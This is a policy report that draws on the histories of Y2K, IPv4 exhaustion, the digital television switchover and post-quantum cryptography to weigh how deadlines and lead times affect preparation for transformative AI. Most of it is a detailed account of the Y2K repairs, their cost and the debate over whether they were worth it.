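# What Y2K, IPv4 exhaustion, the digital television switchover and post-quantum cryptography show about preparing for transformative AI

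## Three kinds of deadline, and what transformative AI means

Some technical changes give years of notice. Long before the year 2000, programmers knew that software storing the year as two digits could misread "00" as 1900. Network engineers knew that the limited supply of IPv4 addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, would run out. Governments announced the end of analogue television years before the broadcasts stopped. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Cryptographers have known since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor published a method, that a large enough quantum computer could break encryption on which most internet traffic depends.

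People prepared for these changes with uneven results. Organisations repaired most of their critical software before 1 January 2000, but much of the internet still runs on IPv4. Many countries have ended analogue broadcasting, some after postponements. The move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and signature methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, is unfinished. Many economists and AI researchers now say another change is coming: transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. There is no agreed date for it. Preparing for it will be easier if we know what made people act early or late in the older cases, and how much of that still applies without an agreed date.

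### Fixed, set and forecast dates

A fixed date follows from the calendar or from how a system works, and nobody can move it. No government could have postponed 1 January 2000, for example. A set date is one that a government or company chooses and can later change. A forecast date is an estimate of when something will happen, and it changes with the evidence.

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had a fixed date, and the television switchover had set dates. IPv4 exhaustion had a forecast date, because it depended on how quickly demand used up the stock of addresses. Post-quantum cryptography has a forecast date for the danger and set dates for the response. The danger is Q-Day, the day a quantum computer can first break widely used public-key encryption, and specialists disagree about when it will come. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, urges organisations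 to update their encryption by 2035, according to the trade publication IT Brew. AI law and company policy so far rely on set dates and on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability at which a developer must take stated precautions.

Some of the people who did the Y2K repairs think the kind of date matters. Roger Grimes, who had a Y2K consulting business, told IT Brew 25 years later that a defined date "was probably a blessing". IT Brew contrasted this with quantum code-breaking, which will not arrive at an agreed time. Grimes's comment is one practitioner's recollection of a success. *Quantum Advantage and Y2K Bug* (Zhang, Miranskyy and Rjaibi, 2019) compares the two problems more systematically. In both, engineers know the root cause, and the repair is simple to describe but hard to carry out. However, Y2K failures would follow a known date, whereas nobody knows when quantum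 attacks will come.

Comparing Y2K with post-quantum cryptography therefore comes fairly close to testing how a fixed date affects preparation, but the test is imperfect because the two threats also differ in how visible their harm is. Two-digit years threatened to stop systems or corrupt their records, which owners would usually notice. A quantum attack also threatens secrecy, and a spy can copy encrypted data today and read it once a capable quantum computer exists. Some of the harm may begin unnoticed before Q-Day, which could weaken the urge to prepare even if the date were known.

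### Lead time

Lead time is how long the preparation takes. A job that takes seven years and has to be ready in five should have started two years ago, even though nothing has broken and the deadline still looks far off. If the deadline is T years away and the lead time is L years, the last safe moment to start is T − L years from now, which is already in the past if L is larger than T.

Only L is uncertain when the date is fixed, but a forecast date makes T uncertain too, so the last safe start depends on how much risk the planner will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters put the chance of the event at one in five within five years and one in two within twelve. Two planners who accept this forecast can still need different start dates. One who accepts an even chance of being late can wait five years before starting the seven-year job. One who wants a four-in-five chance of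 being ready in time needed to start two years ago.

Lead times are also easy to underestimate. Zhang and colleagues reckon that a large company may need many months, if not years, just to find all the vulnerable components and work out what to do about them. Part of the reason is that systems depend on one another. *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (2024) gives a mathematical model of such a change, in which organisations have to replace some groups of systems together, and lose functions along the way if they replace systems in an incompatible order. Hiring more programmers presumably shortens each step but does less to reduce the delay from having to take the steps in order. The paper's example of a slow change is the move from IPv4 to its successor, IPv6, which took more than 20 years.

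### What transformative AI means

The standard definition of transformative AI dates from 2016, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used the term for AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across this definition misunderstood it. It reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

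Transformative AI is defined by its effects and does not have to think like a person, unlike artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the breadth of the term but found it too loose, and split it into three levels. At the lowest level, AI changes one domain in a way that people cannot in practice reverse, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. At the middle level, it changes most of life, as electricity did. Only the top level, which they call "radically transformative", involves change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and this report uses "transformative AI" in that sense.

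*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. If it has been growing by 1 percent a year, it doubles in about 70 years; at 3 to 5 percent, it doubles in 14 to 23. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires machines to be able to do every economically valuable task better than humans. An economy could meet the productivity threshold while people still did much of the work.

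*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 under three assumptions about the degree of change AI brings. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic. Output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI if change is modest, 8.3 percent higher if it is substantial, and 32 percent higher if it is extreme. The paper uses "transformative" only for the extreme case, in which the economy grows by 15 percent a year by 2030 and workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. It gives no probabilities for the three scenarios. Almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027, and the muted effects in the labour market so far fit both a modest future and the early stage of an extreme one.

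That makes it hard to name a day of arrival, and some researchers think the idea of one is a mistake. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AGI has no equivalent of the explosion that showed the builders of the atomic bomb they had succeeded. No particular level of ability has special significance, it argues, and the effects depend on what people later do with the system, so observers could recognise AGI only in retrospect. Even in the industrial revolution, growth averaged below 3 percent a year; it was remarkable because it continued for decades.

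Their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses electricity as the precedent. Factories gained little in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the new power source. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at different speeds in different sectors, even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. Rapid adoption across the economy would therefore refute them, but rapid advances in the laboratory would not.

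*We Must Act Now* (2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, warns instead that the transformation could be larger than the industrial revolution and happen far faster. Korinek, one of the organisers, said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give only a few years. The disagreement is about how quickly firms and institutions can reorganise. It matters a great deal for lead time but less for whether there is a single deadline date, because a change that takes a few years has no obvious date either.

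Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, came to a similar view of AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which he no longer thought of it as a moment in time. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest partner, nevertheless depended on one. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, it would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that AGI existed. Six months later the two companies changed the terms so that payments run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The software developer Willison (2026) read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, though the companies do not say so outright. For payments, at least, two companies with good reason to define the threshold carefully replaced it with a set date.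 They said they wanted predictability, and they may have had other commercial motives.

Transformative AI therefore has a forecast date, but two people could look at the same statistics and disagree about whether it had already happened. The date of Q-Day is also uncertain, but the event is definite, because a machine either can or cannot break the encryption. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek acknowledge uncertainty about both timing and feasibility, and say they asked contributors to assume that the technology exists. People who have to prepare for it cannot set the timing aside in this way, and it would help them to know whether smaller changes will come first as a warning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left this open. Steam power began a much wider transformation, while nuclear weapons changed war but did not directly lead to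 anything broader. A radical advance could also arrive without lesser ones before it.

### The questions for each case

Six questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a software fault and a television signal.

- Who or what fixed the date, and who could move it? Anyone with the power to postpone a deadline will hear from those who want it postponed.
- Did people know the repair at the start? If not, research has to come first, and nobody can say reliably how long research will take.
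- Who paid for the preparation, and who would have suffered from a failure? Self-interest does much of the work when these are the same people.
- Did a workaround exist? A workaround is a partial measure that removes the pressure to make the full change. *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* mentions one from the IPv4 case, network address translation, which lets many devices share an address.
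- Who checked progress? An organisation may report that it is ready because it has tested its systems, or because somebody sent it a form.
- What happened on the day, if there was a day? A quiet one can mean that the preparation worked or that the danger was small, and it takes further evidence to tell which.

### Why these cases, and how far to trust them

The cases are useful mainly because they differ. Together they cover all three kinds of deadline, and their outcomes varied, so comparing them can show what separates success from delay. As with AI, the technology in each case is part of the systems of a great many organisations, so no single body could do all the work. The report also covers the dates and thresholds in AI law and company policy because they are the attempts so far to set deadlines for AI itself.

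*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends historical comparison as one way to make policy about harms that have not yet occurred. It draws on the history of the oil and tobacco industries but cautions that AI need not follow the same path. That caution applies at least as strongly to comparisons with Y2K. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear technology, repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe about biases in the historical record and about the "n=1 problem". With a single case, nobody can tell which of its features produced the result.

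Four cases are only a little better. Even if each of the first five questions had two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Several possible causes will inevitably appear together, with no case that has one without the others. The cases are also not a random sample. People remember Y2K because it had a name, a date and a lot of publicity, but they tend to forget changes that engineers finished without fuss and warnings that came to nothing.

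A single case can refute a claim that something always happens. If IPv4 addresses ran out and most networks carried on using IPv4, then scarcity does not always force a replacement. A case can also show how a particular decision came about, through records of what people wrote and spent at the time. A claim about what usually happens would need a much longer list of transitions, including uneventful ones.

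## How the year 2000 computer problem was repaired

The Y2K fault came from storing years as two digits. Suppose a computer works out people's ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1950, it correctly computes 99 − 50 = 49 in 1999, but in 2000 it computes 00 − 50 = −50. Loeb (2026) uses this example in *New Initials, Old Issues* and adds that it was nearly impossible to predict what a particular system would do with such a number. It might carry on unharmed, save the wrong figure in its records, or stop working.

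Programs also compare dates, and these comparisons began to fail years before 2000. In 1997, a program that compared two-digit years would treat a card expiring in "00" as 97 years out of date. Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K work internationally for the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche, repeats a story about the British retailer Marks and Spencer in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In the late 1980s, the retailer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Two-digit years also give the wrong age for anyone over 100. In 1992, an infant class in Winona, in the United States, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join because she was born in "88" and 92 − 88 = 4.

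Several related faults added to the work. Some programmers had used the year 99 as a marker for the last record in a file, which would cause errors in 1999. Others knew that century years are usually not leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400, so their programs had no 29 February 2000. The clocks in many personal computers kept a two-digit year, with the century in a separate memory location that did not update automatically.

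### How two digits became the standard

Leaving out the century made sense at first. In the 1960s programmers often kept data on punched cards with 80 columns, and a four-digit year would have used two more columns, or 2.5 percent of the card, for every date. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself, had been proud of the space he saved, and had never imagined they would last more than a few years.

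Storage became cheap, but the two-digit year remained, partly because official standards had adopted it. In November 1968, the US National Bureau of Standards issued FIPS PUB 4, the federal government's standard for dates. It represented dates with six digits but allowed four-digit years for data covering more than one century. ANSI X3.30-1971, the equivalent voluntary standard from the American National Standards Institute, also allowed users to shorten the year. A January 1970 draft, American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, made two digits the rule and allowed four where "certain applications" needed them.

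Neither standard prohibited four digits, and the ANSI draft covered only data that passed between machines. But once organisations exchanged dates in six digits, any one of them that changed to eight would have had to convert the dates it sent and received. Large buyers and sellers also favoured two-digit years. *Y2K* (Taylor, TIME, 1999) reports that the Bureau kept the two-digit year under pressure from the Pentagon, and that IBM used it in the System/360, the dominant business computer of the 1960s.

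The government was slow to correct this. The National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988) replaced FIPS PUB 4 and made four digits the normal form, but users could still omit the century where it was "to be implied". A federal agency could therefore write a new system in 1989 that followed the standard and would fail eleven years later. The next replacement, NIST's *Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange* (1998), appeared in November 1998 to support the year 2000 conversion, when most of the repair work should already have been finished. (NIST is the Bureau's later name.)

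### From the first warnings to action

Robert Bemer, an American programmer who helped write the business programming language COBOL, usually gets credit for the first published warning. According to Taylor, Bemer and 47 other computer scientists had been lobbying for four-digit years since 1960. The warning in Bemer's *What's the Date?* (1971) is easy to miss. The article explains why the Honeywell Computer Journal wrote the year before the month and day, and a note at the end advises "extreme caution" in shortening the year for machine processing, without mentioning the year 2000. Bemer warned again in the magazine Interface Age in 1979, this time stating explicitly that a program that dropped the first two digits "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000".

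Even Bemer sometimes put other goals ahead of a four-digit year. In July 1970, while working at General Electric, he drafted a directive to bring the company's files into line with the American National Standards Committee X3 draft and three other standards. It called for a survey of every date field in the division's data files and customer software, followed by a gradual conversion. The Y2K repairs began the same way 25 years later. But Bemer wanted to put the year first so that dates would sort correctly, and the format he proposed, YYMMDD, would have left the century out of every converted date.

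Others noticed the problem independently. In 1977, Peter de Jager, a young computer operator at IBM in Canada, told his manager that a banking system would not work in 2000, and the manager laughed. Jerome and Marilyn Murray published a book on the subject, *Computers in Crisis*, in 1984 (*Year 2000 problem*). In the 1985 online discussion *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, one participant guessed that IBM would "get moving" around 1995. IBM announced its plans to help customers that year. De Jager's 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" had drawn wide attention, and by 1995 he was giving more than 85 lectures a year.

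Programmers knew about the fault and joked about it at conferences. They probably put off the repair because they expected to have replaced their programs, or changed jobs, before 2000. In 1979, with 21 years to go, it was reasonable to leave an old program alone if it really was about to be retired. It was much harder to justify writing new programs with the same fault, because four-digit years would have cost little extra by the 1980s and each new program added to the eventual repair.

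Repairs could take a careful organisation several years. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its repairs by December 1996, after spending seven years and $30 million on them, according to a briefing for the UK Parliament that Thomas quotes. It must have started around 1989. An organisation that needed seven years to finish before 2000 had to start by the beginning of 1993, before most of the publicity.

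The same briefing reports a May 1995 survey of 535 British public and private organisations, in which 70 percent of IT managers but only 15 percent of senior managers were fully aware of the problem. Only 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit, with four and a half years left. Most of the people who understood the fault did not set budgets, so more technical warnings to technical staff would probably have changed little.

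### Finding, correcting and testing

Most projects followed the same steps: list the systems, work out which ones had the fault and which mattered, correct them, test them and put them back into use. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a guide for federal agencies, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), that described the work as massive and complex but "not technically challenging".

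Making the list was hard because many organisations did not know what they had. The head of the federal effort said that no US agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. When Thomas addressed 60 departmental IT directors from one of Britain's largest listed companies, none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had kept their own copies of the source code (the text of a program that people can read and edit), changed it without recording the changes, and then left.

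The next step was to evaluate each system, which often meant checking many systems to find a few faults. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small industrial computers that control its machinery. About 10 percent used dates, and 4 percent of those, or three or four computers, had a problem. Kraft had to test them all because it did not know in advance which ones were faulty, and a fault could mean undercooked food. A UK government report put failure rates at around 5 percent for embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) in general, but between 50 and 80 percent for the more sophisticated ones.

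After engineers corrected a system, it still had to exchange dates with systems that used the old format. GAO recommended "bridges", programs that convert dates as they pass between systems, and "filters", which catch bad dates. These programs let organisations repair their systems one at a time, but also gave them more software to test.

Testing took the most effort. GAO expected it to last more than a year and use over half of an agency's Y2K budget. Testers started with single programs, moved on to groups of programs that worked together, and finally ran whole systems on real data. They also set the clocks forward, preferably on separate machines so that false dates could not get into live records. When Chrysler did this at a Michigan car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. A similar test of the systems for London's Millennium Dome produced so many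 errors at simulated midnight that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

GAO estimated that formal testing finds 80 to 90 percent of software errors and that the rest appear in use, so it wanted agencies to complete their final tests by autumn 1999 and leave time for late corrections. To allow enough time for testing, they had to finish correcting programs by mid-1998. But at the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 major departments and agencies had worked out what they had to correct. The other half accounted for about 70 percent of the estimated cost.

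### Three ways to repair a date

The thorough method was date expansion, in which programmers changed every two-digit year to four digits. This left no ambiguity and made the software easier to maintain, but it was expensive because the programs, the stored data and every connected system had to change consistently, sometimes across a whole supply chain.

In windowing, which was cheaper, programmers left the data unchanged and added a rule for guessing the century. In Thomas's example, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. In 2000, it correctly calculates the age of someone born in 1950 as 2000 − 1950 = 50. But two digits can distinguish only 100 years, so the rule can cover later years only by giving up earlier ones. The program would read a birth year of 1915 as 2015 and give an age of −15.

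Any window has the same limit. If the program reads numbers below p as 20-something and the rest as 19-something, it handles only the years from 1900 + p to 1999 + p. With p = 20, that is 1920 to 2019. Different companies chose different values. A manual from the software company BMC describes products that read numbers below 56 as belonging to the 21st century. Two systems with different windows can exchange the same two digits and disagree about what they mean:

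| Stored year | Window with p = 20 | Window with p = 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 19 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 20 | 1920 | 2020 |
| 55 | 1955 | 2055 |
| 56 | 1956 | 1956 |

Connected companies therefore had to agree on a window, which reduced the saving. Programmers could also easily miss one of the many places that needed the rule. Some used a sliding window, which does not expire because it moves forward with the current date, although it still covers only 100 years at a time.

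The remaining option was to replace the system. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this, and Thomas notes that they made more profit from it. Most companies added new features, which made the projects longer. Some ran short of time and cut their testing short, so they replaced a date fault they knew about with new software whose faults they had not found.

Estimates in 1996 put the cost of repairing business software on mainframes, the large central computers of the time, at $1 to $2 a line, and experts expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. DCRT (1996), a newsletter from the computing division of the US National Institutes of Health, quoted an estimate of $3.6 to $4.2 million for a company with 8,000 programs, or roughly $450 to $525 a program. According to Thomas, the price instead fell to a few cents a line because automated tools became very good at finding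 and correcting dates.

John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, writes in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* that the Social Security Administration had more than 50 million lines to check. Checking 50 million lines would cost $200 million at $4 a line and $2.5 million at five cents. No agency paid a single price for all its code, but the range shows how much the tools could save. They also shortened the lead time, which helped countries and companies that had started late and could use tools the early starters had paid to develop.

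### Who applied the pressure

By 1997, auditors were raising Y2K with directors who had ignored their IT managers. Auditors have to judge whether a company can stay in business, so most audit firms wrote to their clients that year to say they would need assurance about critical systems before approving the accounts. Thomas describes companies rushing to get certificates from suppliers and to correct or replace equipment, and he considers audit requirements one reason boards acted. He worked for the consulting arm of an audit firm, so he saw this closely but also had a commercial interest in it.

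The letters had a cost. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy a newer model. Buyers needed an agreed test of what "compliant" meant, and the British standards body BSI published one in January 1997. It had four rules:

- no value of the current date may interrupt operation;
- functions that depend on dates must behave the same before, during and after 2000;
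- the century must be stated or follow from an unambiguous rule;
- 2000 must count as a leap year.

The third rule allowed windowing.

Visa, then a consortium of 20,000 banks, could fine its own members. It faced the problem early because cards issued in 1997 expired in 2000. About 10 percent of card terminals could not handle these cards, so Visa first asked banks to stop issuing cards with "00" dates. A year after its first compliance deadline, an estimated 1.3 million outlets still did not comply, and Visa announced monthly fines. Thomas gives the maximum as £10,000 a month but also quotes a report of charges between £600 and £100,000, depending on a bank's volume of business. The fines made banks that delayed pay for some of the trouble they were causing shops and other banks.

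Congress had no such penalty for federal agencies and relied on publicity. A House subcommittee held the first hearing on Y2K in April 1996, and committees held over 100 in the next four years. The subcommittee also graded agencies on a report card. The Department of Energy later said that such visible measures got senior managers' attention, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of lessons from the federal effort.

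President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, with Koskinen in charge. It had less than two years and little power over private companies, so Koskinen worked mainly through trade associations. The council set up more than 25 working groups for sectors such as electricity and finance, each led by one or more federal bodies. To press state governments, Koskinen invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting with the National Governors' Association, expecting that no governor would want to be the only one without a coordinator. He also persuaded industries to publish quarterly progress reports from January 1999. The oil and gas industry feared that reporting its work as 40 percent complete would cause alarm, but Koskinen argued that people would believe a later claim of completion only if the early figures were honest.

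Soon after Koskinen started, the finance and telecommunications industries told him that lawyers were their biggest obstacle. Competitors who shared information about faulty products might break antitrust law, and a company that gave out information in good faith could be sued if it turned out to be wrong. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which gave companies limited protection when they shared this information. Large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and the leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences where local distributors could learn about faults in embedded chips and how to test for them. These examples come from the council, which had asked for the law, and nobody can say how much of this would have happened without it. But the law removed a specific obstacle at little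 cost, and Congress could have passed it years earlier.

Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding that October for needs that agencies had discovered too late to include in their normal budgets. The government's personnel office let agencies rehire retired programmers without the usual cut in pay or pension. The Treasury said it could not have repaired some of its critical systems in time without the emergency money.

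### Federal progress and its rising cost

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, collected progress reports from agencies every quarter. In May 1997 it reported that 21 percent of mission-critical systems in the 24 major departments and agencies were compliant. By December 1999 the figure was 99.9 percent. Most of the errors that agencies reported after the change to 2000 were minor. The percentages cover only systems that agencies had classed as mission-critical, and they were based on the agencies' own reports, though independent reviewers checked much of the work. The Defense Department's auditors alone wrote more than 200 reports on it.

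The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, made one of the larger recoveries. In January 1998 GAO found that it had no central Y2K management, no complete inventory and no schedule. The agency then set up a strong programme office, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent. It helped that in December 1997 OMB had brought forward its deadline for having repaired systems in use, from November 1999 to March 1999. Agencies that missed the deadline still had nine months before 2000 instead of a few weeks.

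Agencies badly underestimated the cost. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) gives the estimates for the 24 departments and agencies over time:

| Date of estimate | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| February 1997 | $2.3 billion |
| February 1998 | $4.7 billion |
| February 1999 | $7.5 billion |
| May 1999 | $8.7 billion |

The estimate for the Department of Health and Human Services rose about twelvefold, from $91 million to $1.1 billion. These increases came while the price of repairing a line of code was falling. But agencies also had to pay for testing their systems and replacing personal computers and network equipment, and many had made their first estimates before finishing their inventories. Even the final figures are uncertain, because nine of the 24 agencies told GAO that they had not tracked their Y2K spending separately up to 1998.

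Most of the spending came late. Agencies reported costs of about $72 million in fiscal year 1996, $830 million in 1997 and over $2.7 billion in 1998. These add up to less than half of the $8.7 billion, with fifteen months left before the deadline. Spending at this rate can make up for some lost time, but only if the repair is already known. OMB made a similar point in its comments on GAO's review, saying that Y2K had been much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing, because Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline and needed no long-term research.

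### Expired windows and the year 2038

Windowing fixed the problem only until a set date. On 1 January 2020, any program that still used the 00 to 19 window began to read the current year as 1920. Some systems failed that week, though it is not always clear that an old Y2K repair was the cause. Parking meters in New York stopped accepting cards because their payment software contained an end date of 1 January 2020 that the supplier had not extended. Press reports linked this to windowing, but software can contain an end date for other reasons.

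Splunk, which makes software that companies use to search their computer records, is a clearer case. It had to warn customers that unpatched copies would stop recognising two-digit years in 2020, because the software accepted them only up to 19. Splunk dates from 2003, so its programmers wrote a new window after the Y2K repairs were over. As Thomas says, nobody knows how many systems will fail when other windows end. Windows that follow the BMC rule last until the end of 2055.

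The year 2038 problem is the next one with a fixed date, and it comes from the way many computers count time. Unix and the systems descended from it, including Linux, store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Older versions keep this number in 32 binary digits, one of which records the sign. The largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which the count will reach at 03:14:07 Universal Time on 19 January 2038. One second later, the count will become a large negative number, which the computer will read as a date in December 1901.

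The thorough repair is to store the time in 64 binary digits (bits), which are enough for about 292 billion years. As with date expansion, programs that exchange times have to agree on the new size. Most desktop computers and servers already use 64 bits, and much of the shared software for older types of machine has also changed. The core of Linux has supported 64-bit time on 32-bit machines since version 5.6 in 2020, and the main Linux programming library followed in 2021. Debian 13, a widely used version of Linux released in August 2025, uses 64-bit time on every type of processor it supports except the old 32-bit PC, which it left unchanged so that existing programs would still run.

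As of 2026, the hardest systems to repair are those that people install and then rarely update, such as industrial controllers. Their owners have to find them, learn whether the supplier still exists, and then update or replace them. Modern computers can also have the fault in their stored data. In version 8 of the database MySQL, one common type of date column stops at the 2038 limit even on a 64-bit machine. In 2024, MariaDB, a database descended from MySQL, applied windowing to its version of that column. It used the same 32 binary digits for positive numbers only, which moved the limit to February 2106, a gain of 68 years for little effort.

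In December 2026, the 2038 deadline is just over eleven years away, about as far off as 2000 was at the end of 1988. Systems that process future dates will run into the problem sooner, as the card terminals did in 1997. A bank that grants a 15-year loan today has to calculate payments up to 2041.

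## Whether the year 2000 repairs were worth their cost

Nobody has established whether the Y2K repairs were worth what they cost, though the answer would help anyone deciding how much to spend on the 2038 problem. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, which the officials in charge of the repairs took as a sign that they had succeeded and critics took as a sign that the danger had been small.

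The Australian economist John Quiggin made the critics' argument in newspaper columns before 2000 and set it out in full in *The Y2K scare* (2004). He accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems and had some side benefits, but concludes that most of the money was wasted.

### Quiggin's argument

Software has always had faults, and organisations are used to coping with them. Where a failure would be dangerous, engineers design equipment to fail safely. For example, the barriers at a railway crossing drop if the power goes off. Much of the alarm about Y2K concerned embedded systems, because fixing most of them meant scrapping the equipment. Quiggin points out that many of these devices lost the date whenever someone changed the battery, so they could hardly have needed the right date to work.

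That left ordinary software, which is usually repaired only after it goes wrong, a policy called fix on failure. Quiggin thinks this policy would have served almost everyone except the owners of a few mission-critical systems.

Some of the evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems and Eastern Europe did almost nothing, but neither had serious trouble. In the United States, surveys suggested that many of the country's 23 million small businesses were not ready, but few of them reported failures.

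Quiggin also argues that failures in 1999 could be used to predict those in 2000. Gartner, a consultancy that sold Y2K advice, expected 35 percent of failures during 1999, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent during the rest of 2000. On those figures, 2000 would bring about 1.9 times as many failures as 1999 (65/35). Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even if all repairs stopped.

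In this account, organisations carried on because managers feared blame. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if anything broke, while recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk, because people would credit the repairs for a quiet New Year. Quiggin adds that fear of lawsuits made this worse in English-speaking countries, above all the United States.

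The point about blame is convincing, and it holds even if everyone was honest, but the point about English-speaking countries is weaker. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes under United Nations sponsorship, compared what 50 countries had spent per telephone line, using lines as a rough measure of how many automated systems each country had. Sweden, whose legal tradition differs from that of the English-speaking countries, spent the most at $318 a line, compared with about $195 in the United States. Bulgaria spent the least, at $2. Dependence on computers seems to explain more of the pattern than lawsuits do.

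### The advantage of starting late

One reply to the Italian example is that Italy did prepare, but late and cheaply. Thomas quotes figures from the research firm IDC that put Italy's 1999 spending at $2.5 billion, or $97 a telephone line, which was half the American rate for that year. But the United States had probably done most of its spending by then. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives IDC's estimate of the American total as $134 billion, or nearly $780 a line. If Italy spent little before 1999, it got a similar result for about an eighth of the cost per line.

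The price of repairing a line of code had fallen to a few cents by then, and late starters also spent less on finding the faults. At first nobody knew where a power station or a lift might contain a chip that depended on the date. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the early starters tested everything and found that the serious risks were confined to a small number of situations, so later starters did not have to repeat those tests. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem adds that multinational companies had repaired their foreign plants and put pressure on the countries around them. Some organisations just turned their clocks back, which left the fault in place.

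Robin Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, a British body set up to raise awareness of Y2K. In *Y2K aftermath*, he says that large companies in Italy and Spain had worked on the problem even though their governments said less about it. This explanation would be more persuasive if Taskforce 2000 had offered it earlier, but in November 1999 the group was advising travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year.

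Quiggin replied that if late starters could borrow other people's results, the job cannot have required everyone to check vast numbers of devices, and Australia could have waited too. In hindsight, this seems right for a medium-sized country. But somebody had to pay for the tools and testing, and if every country had waited, there would have been nothing to borrow. Waiting was also risky, because in 1996 experts expected the price of repairs to rise. The Italian case therefore shows that the last countries to prepare could do so cheaply, but not what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

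Eastern Europe is harder to explain this way, because it did so little even at the end. Guenier says that these countries depended less on computers and were more used to things going wrong. Quiggin replies that countries with old mainframes and old software should have had the most faults. One report that GAO collected fits both views, because the fault was real and people coped with it. Kazakhstan said that staff at a power station had been running a process by hand since 1 January, because there was no money to replace the faulty systems. Each generating unit had 250 devices to control.

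### How much a quiet 1999 could show

Quiggin's calculation assumes that the failures of 1999 were a fair sample of those to come. Programs that work with future dates had to handle the year 2000 before it began, but a controller that uses only the current date would not do so until midnight on 31 December. Few failures in 1999 are therefore weak evidence of how such controllers would behave. Gartner's own chart, which the Senate committee reprinted, shows a separate spike for embedded systems.

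Many critical systems had also been repaired by early 1999, so there would have been few failures that year even if the original danger was large. Only unrepaired systems can show what the fault would have done. Quiggin says that some organisations that began their 2000 financial year in 1999 were poorly prepared, but he does not say how many.

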